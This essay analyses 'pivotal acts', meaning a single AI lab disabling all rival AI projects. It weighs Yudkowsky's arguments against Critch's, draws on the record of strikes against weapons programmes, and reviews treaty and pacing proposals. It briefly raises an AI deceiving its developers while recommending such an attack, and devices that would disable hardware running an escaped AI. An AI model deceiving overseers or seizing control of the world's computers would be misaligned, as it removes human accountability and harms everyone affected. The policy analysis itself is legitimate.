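Some people expect that rival governments won't deter each other or agree on limits in time. They conclude that the first developer to build a powerful AI it can control should use it to stop everyone else. This is what most people now mean by a pivotal act. The history of attacks on weapons programs is strong evidence against an attempt that misses some rivals or has to be repeated. We can learn much less from it about an attempt that succeeds completely, because no attacker has ever done that.

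### The case for acting alone

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expects that two years after one developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. He argues that if all the powerful developers held back together, they would only postpone the danger, unless progress in both chips and software stopped everywhere. A careful developer that built only weak, harmless AI would not solve the problem either, because a less careful one could catch up six months later.

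Yudkowsky concludes that somebody has to stop others from building AGI while only one or a few developers have it. He argues that an AI too weak to be dangerous could not do this, and that if some modest step were enough, people could take it now without waiting for AI. In his view, the AI that does it must therefore be capable of killing everyone, and its makers must get it to do one enormous task safely the first time. He would accept an AI that could do the job with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thinks everyone will almost certainly die otherwise.

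Defenders of the idea also argue that its critics have no better alternative. One commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch's first essay, wrote that people who talk about pivotal acts imagine a world like the present one, where most organisations are not worried about extinction. Leaving the job to the United Nations doesn't help if nobody can get the UN to care, the commenter argued, and "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Another defender, in the LessWrong discussion of the essay, objected that Critch had listed the difficulties of acting alone without showing that getting every major government to act together would be easier.

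The nuclear record partly supports these defenders. As Robert Johnson had expected, China tested its bomb before anyone could negotiate a treaty that might have justified force against it.

### Critch's case against

Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets every project continue, one of them probably will. He denies that the first group with safe AGI must therefore attack the others. Before building safe AGI, a company will probably develop other startling abilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who did not believe they were possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

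He also thinks the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. A laboratory that plans to shut down its competitors has to hire people who will accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions will avoid it, and its staff will start to distrust each other as the team grows and newcomers question the mission. Employees who leave will take news of the plan to other companies, which will fear for their property and even their safety, and race harder. If the laboratory gets a powerful tool, it will be under pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can defend themselves.

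Critch's alternative, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, is to reach the same result through many institutions. He imagines a much more secure internet and a network of devices that could disable any hardware apparently running an AI that had escaped control. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on the world, but Critch would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed a part of it. He thinks the process would be safer, because the world would change piece by piece, and easier, because nobody would seem to be planning to change it alone, though he does not predict that it will succeed.

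Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what violence Critch had in mind for countries that refused to take part. Another commenter asked what the system would do if it were based in the United States and detected a dangerous AI in China or Russia. If each government operated only the devices on its own territory, nobody would have to attack across a border. But if a country refused to take part, the others would again have to choose between using force and leaving it alone.

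Much of this disagreement comes down to how dangerous the other developers are and how likely governments are to stop them. Let *h* be the chance of catastrophe if the other developers carry on, and *z* the chance that governments stop them together. Without a pivotal act, the risk is (1 − *z*)*h*. Let *a* be the chance that the act itself causes a catastrophe, and *s* the chance that it stops the others for good if it does not. With the act, and no help from governments if it fails, the risk is

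*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*)*h*.

The figures in the table are invented. Both people think the act has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and, if it doesn't cause one, a 50% chance of working.

| | *h* | *z* | Risk without the act | Risk with the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who shares Yudkowsky's pessimism | 90% | 10% | 81% | 61.5% |
| Someone more hopeful | 30% | 30% | 21% | 40.5% |

The pessimist would act and the other person would not, though they agree about the act itself. But this only compares the choices of a laboratory that already has the necessary AI, and Critch is mainly worried about the years before that. Suppose the pessimist's laboratory has a one in ten chance of building that AI first. Its plan lowers the overall risk by about two percentage points, a tenth of the difference between 81% and 61.5%. If years of fear and racing add slightly more than two points to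 the risk in the other nine cases, the plan does more harm than good, even by the pessimist's figures.

### How the plan compares with past attacks

The evidence is mixed on whether a plan alone provokes people. The Kennedy administration kept its plans against China's bomb secret, and they do not seem to have changed what China did. Stokes's report on AGI was published, and within days it drew a call for China to treat attacks on its data centres as a declaration of war. An AI company whose employees often change jobs would probably find it harder to keep such plans secret than the Kennedy administration did.

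Secrecy would also remove a safeguard that several governments had. Ben-Gurion could rein in the head of Mossad, and the head of the US Air Force could dismiss a general who called for preventive war. If a small group inside a company hid its plan from everyone else, nobody would be able to rein it in.

Past attackers often misjudged their rivals, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. A laboratory that stops all its rivals does not have to work out which projects are dangerous, but it will certainly stop many harmless ones. It also has to judge whether its own AI is safe, probably with no outsider checking. Critch warns that the AI might be deceiving its developers when it recommends or carries out the attack.

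An attacker trying to stop every rival AI project also has to find them all. In 1991 the coalition hit nearly all of Iraq's key nuclear sites but missed the centrifuge program. That program still needed years of work, but an AI project that survived might need only months. If there were 20 serious projects and an independent 95% chance of stopping each, the chance of stopping all of them would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A 95% chance of stopping all 20 would require about a 99.7% chance of stopping each. Developers who suspected an attack was coming would make this harder by hiding their work, as Iraq did after 1981.

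Iraq and Iran both faced repeated attacks, and a pivotal act would also need constant follow-up. Training methods keep improving, and at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, in about two and a half years one chip could do a job that now takes 16. An actor who wanted the halt to last would therefore have to stop research as well as destroy chips. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to that research, but watching them for decades would take something like a government.

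The governments that lost their chips would also have to accept this. They would have lost much of their banking and communications as well as their AI, and some would still have nuclear weapons. An attack on that scale would give them stronger reasons to resist than Saddam had after losing one reactor. The laboratory could prevent retaliation by disarming them too, but that would mean taking over the world to stop a technology.

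Rivals would also have good reason to doubt the laboratory's motives. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, the Security Council objected that Israel's own nuclear sites were uninspected. A laboratory that destroyed every other AI and kept its own would invite the same objection. Rivals might also sabotage the laboratory before it could act, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect. The laboratory could promise to destroy its own AI afterwards, but if it kept that promise, it would have no way to stop others from rebuilding.

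### If it worked completely

Someone who believes in pivotal acts can answer that all these attempts failed because the attackers were too weak. An AI far beyond human ability might find every rival project, stop them all at once without killing anyone, and keep them stopped. The rivals' resolve and their opinion of the laboratory would then not matter. No attacker in the record had that ability, so past failures cannot prove that such an act is impossible.

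But the laboratory would first have to build that AI, in secret or under threat, before anyone else did. Its lead might be a few months, and the closer its rivals came, the less time it would have to make the AI safe. Unlike the Allies, who tried again after failing to destroy the Norwegian heavy water plant, it could not try again after a failure. Yudkowsky himself points out that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all the world's GPUs, if only because people would notice.

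If the laboratory succeeded, whoever directed the AI would be policing the world's computers. The questions Yudkowsky put to Critch apply equally to Yudkowsky's own example. Other governments could not vote the laboratory out, and no court could hold it accountable for its mistakes.

Even an act that stopped every rival might gain little time. It would remove the pressure of competition, but the people in charge could still hurry to build a more powerful AI, perhaps to cure diseases sooner or because they feared that a faction among them would seize control. They would also have to decide what that AI should aim for. If they used a rule for combining people's conflicting wishes, for instance, they might not wait the years it could take to discover a flaw in it.

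Stopping only some developers would achieve less. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky argues that if one company disappeared, others would buy the chips it would have used, and that shutting down 5% of AI research would only slightly delay the same outcome. He makes this point mainly against individuals who might think of attacking AI companies, but it applies just as well to a laboratory that could disable only its nearest competitors.

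Some proposed acts involve no attack. For example, a commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* preferred running simulated researchers at high speed to melting GPUs. The record of bombing and sabotage is no reason to reject this idea. But other developers would keep working, so the simulated researchers would have to find a solution and get everyone to adopt it before one of those developers caused a disaster.

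### Treaties backed by force

Yudkowsky has also proposed a collective route. In TIME in March 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries that joined would track every GPU sold and lower the limit on training as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. Two days later he added a note explaining that he meant conventional weapons and that the nuclear risk would come from the other side's retaliation.

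In that note, he acknowledged that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and that attacking a country outside one would be extraordinary. He offered the Osirak raid as a precedent, writing that without it Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. The evidence from Iraq only weakly supports that claim, and the raid is a worse precedent in law. No treaty authorised it, and Iraq belonged to the NPT while Israel, the attacker, did not. India, Pakistan and Israel all built bombs outside the NPT, and its members never joined together to stop them by force.

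Osirak shows that one government can act on its own judgment and escape serious punishment, but Yudkowsky wants a treaty so that governments do not have to rely on that. He argues in his 2026 essay that lawful force should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". Everyone would know the rule in advance, and any country could stay safe by obeying it. The disarmament of Iraq after 1991 comes closer to this than Osirak, though Iraq accepted the terms only after losing a war.

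The same essay considers what would happen if North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre. The United States and China would tell it to shut the site down, and would destroy the site with conventional weapons if it refused. Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would respond with any of its roughly 50 nuclear bombs, since that would end badly for it. But Clinton held back from striking its reactor in 1994, when it had at most one or two bombs. For the new threat to be credible, leaders would have to fear a data centre far more than Clinton feared a reactor. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says the great powers would have to make that fear clear in advance.

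The later draft agreement from MIRI is much more elaborate. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the California and New York laws, and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, worth about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would all look for violations. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement describes its aim as averting military conflict by giving frightened governments an alternative, with narrow attacks on facilities as a last resort.

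This approach answers two objections to past attacks. The United States and China would give up the same work they denied to others, and members could check for most violations by counting chips instead of guessing at a rival's intentions. But countries outside the agreement would still face coercion without having consented. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would bar them from owning or operating AI chips that might lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also allow lighter checks on military and intelligence data centres, and concede that other countries might find this unfair.

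They concede larger problems too. Because existing chips would stay in use, a country that broke the agreement might build superintelligence before anyone could stop it. Destroying the chips and the factories could extend the time it would need to a decade or more, but would cost much more. They also say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, with no enforcement elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

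Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition and points to former enemies who united against an urgent threat. Those allies wanted to defeat their enemy, but each member of this agreement would also be tempted by the technology it had promised to stop.

### Slowing down without attacking anyone

In July 2026 many of the people best placed to attempt a pivotal act asked a government for help instead. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the leading AI companies asked the United States to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatories on 28 July, and the total later reached 1,171. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and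 Meta's AI division.

This is some evidence for Critch, who expected that companies could enlist outsiders, though the request may not get a response. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down but did not commit anyone to using it. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, commented that no individual actor was willing to stop alone.

Amodei went further in two essays. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvements in AI capabilities. The plan had three steps: independent evaluators inside companies, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China while the United States kept its export controls. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block dangerous training runs or releases under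 a defined procedure. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help improve the next one.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment, alongside the six-week training delay reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used his group's modelling to estimate the effects of such measures. The 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The six-week training delay, with other research continuing, would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, but pausing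 one part of the work clearly delays progress by much less than the length of the pause.

Amodei's plan would have the authority of an elected legislature and evidence from evaluators who could see inside the companies, but neither would matter much to China's leaders. He rejects a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep restricting China's supply of chips. Export controls are far milder than bombing, but China's leaders could still complain, as Iraq could about Israel, that a rival was denying them something it kept for itself.

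The American and Chinese governments have agreed on much less. Their 2026 talks produced only a regular dialogue and the channel for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Both governments accepted the channel freely, which gives it a kind of legitimacy that most of the other plans lack, but it does not limit what either may build.

| | Who would consent | Evidence others could check | Would the sponsors limit themselves? | Accountability |
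|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal act by a laboratory | nobody outside it | none if it was secret | no | none |
| Yudkowsky's 2023 treaty | members, but not the country attacked | records of chip sales, intelligence | yes | none specified |
| MIRI's draft | members, but not outsiders | inspections and chip counts | yes | review by a council |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | the signatories; governments still to be asked | tools not yet built | not yet | none |
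| Amodei's plan | an elected legislature | tests, evaluators inside companies | yes, but not to a general pause | government regulation |
| US–China incident channel | both governments | incident reports | no | none |

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic plan cannot be enough. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China it is serious, and then negotiate. A government that had already stopped its own work would be more persuasive than one that asked its rival to stop first. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume research slowly while looking for ways to slow China down. He has published that fallback, so Chinese negotiators could take it into account before the talks began.
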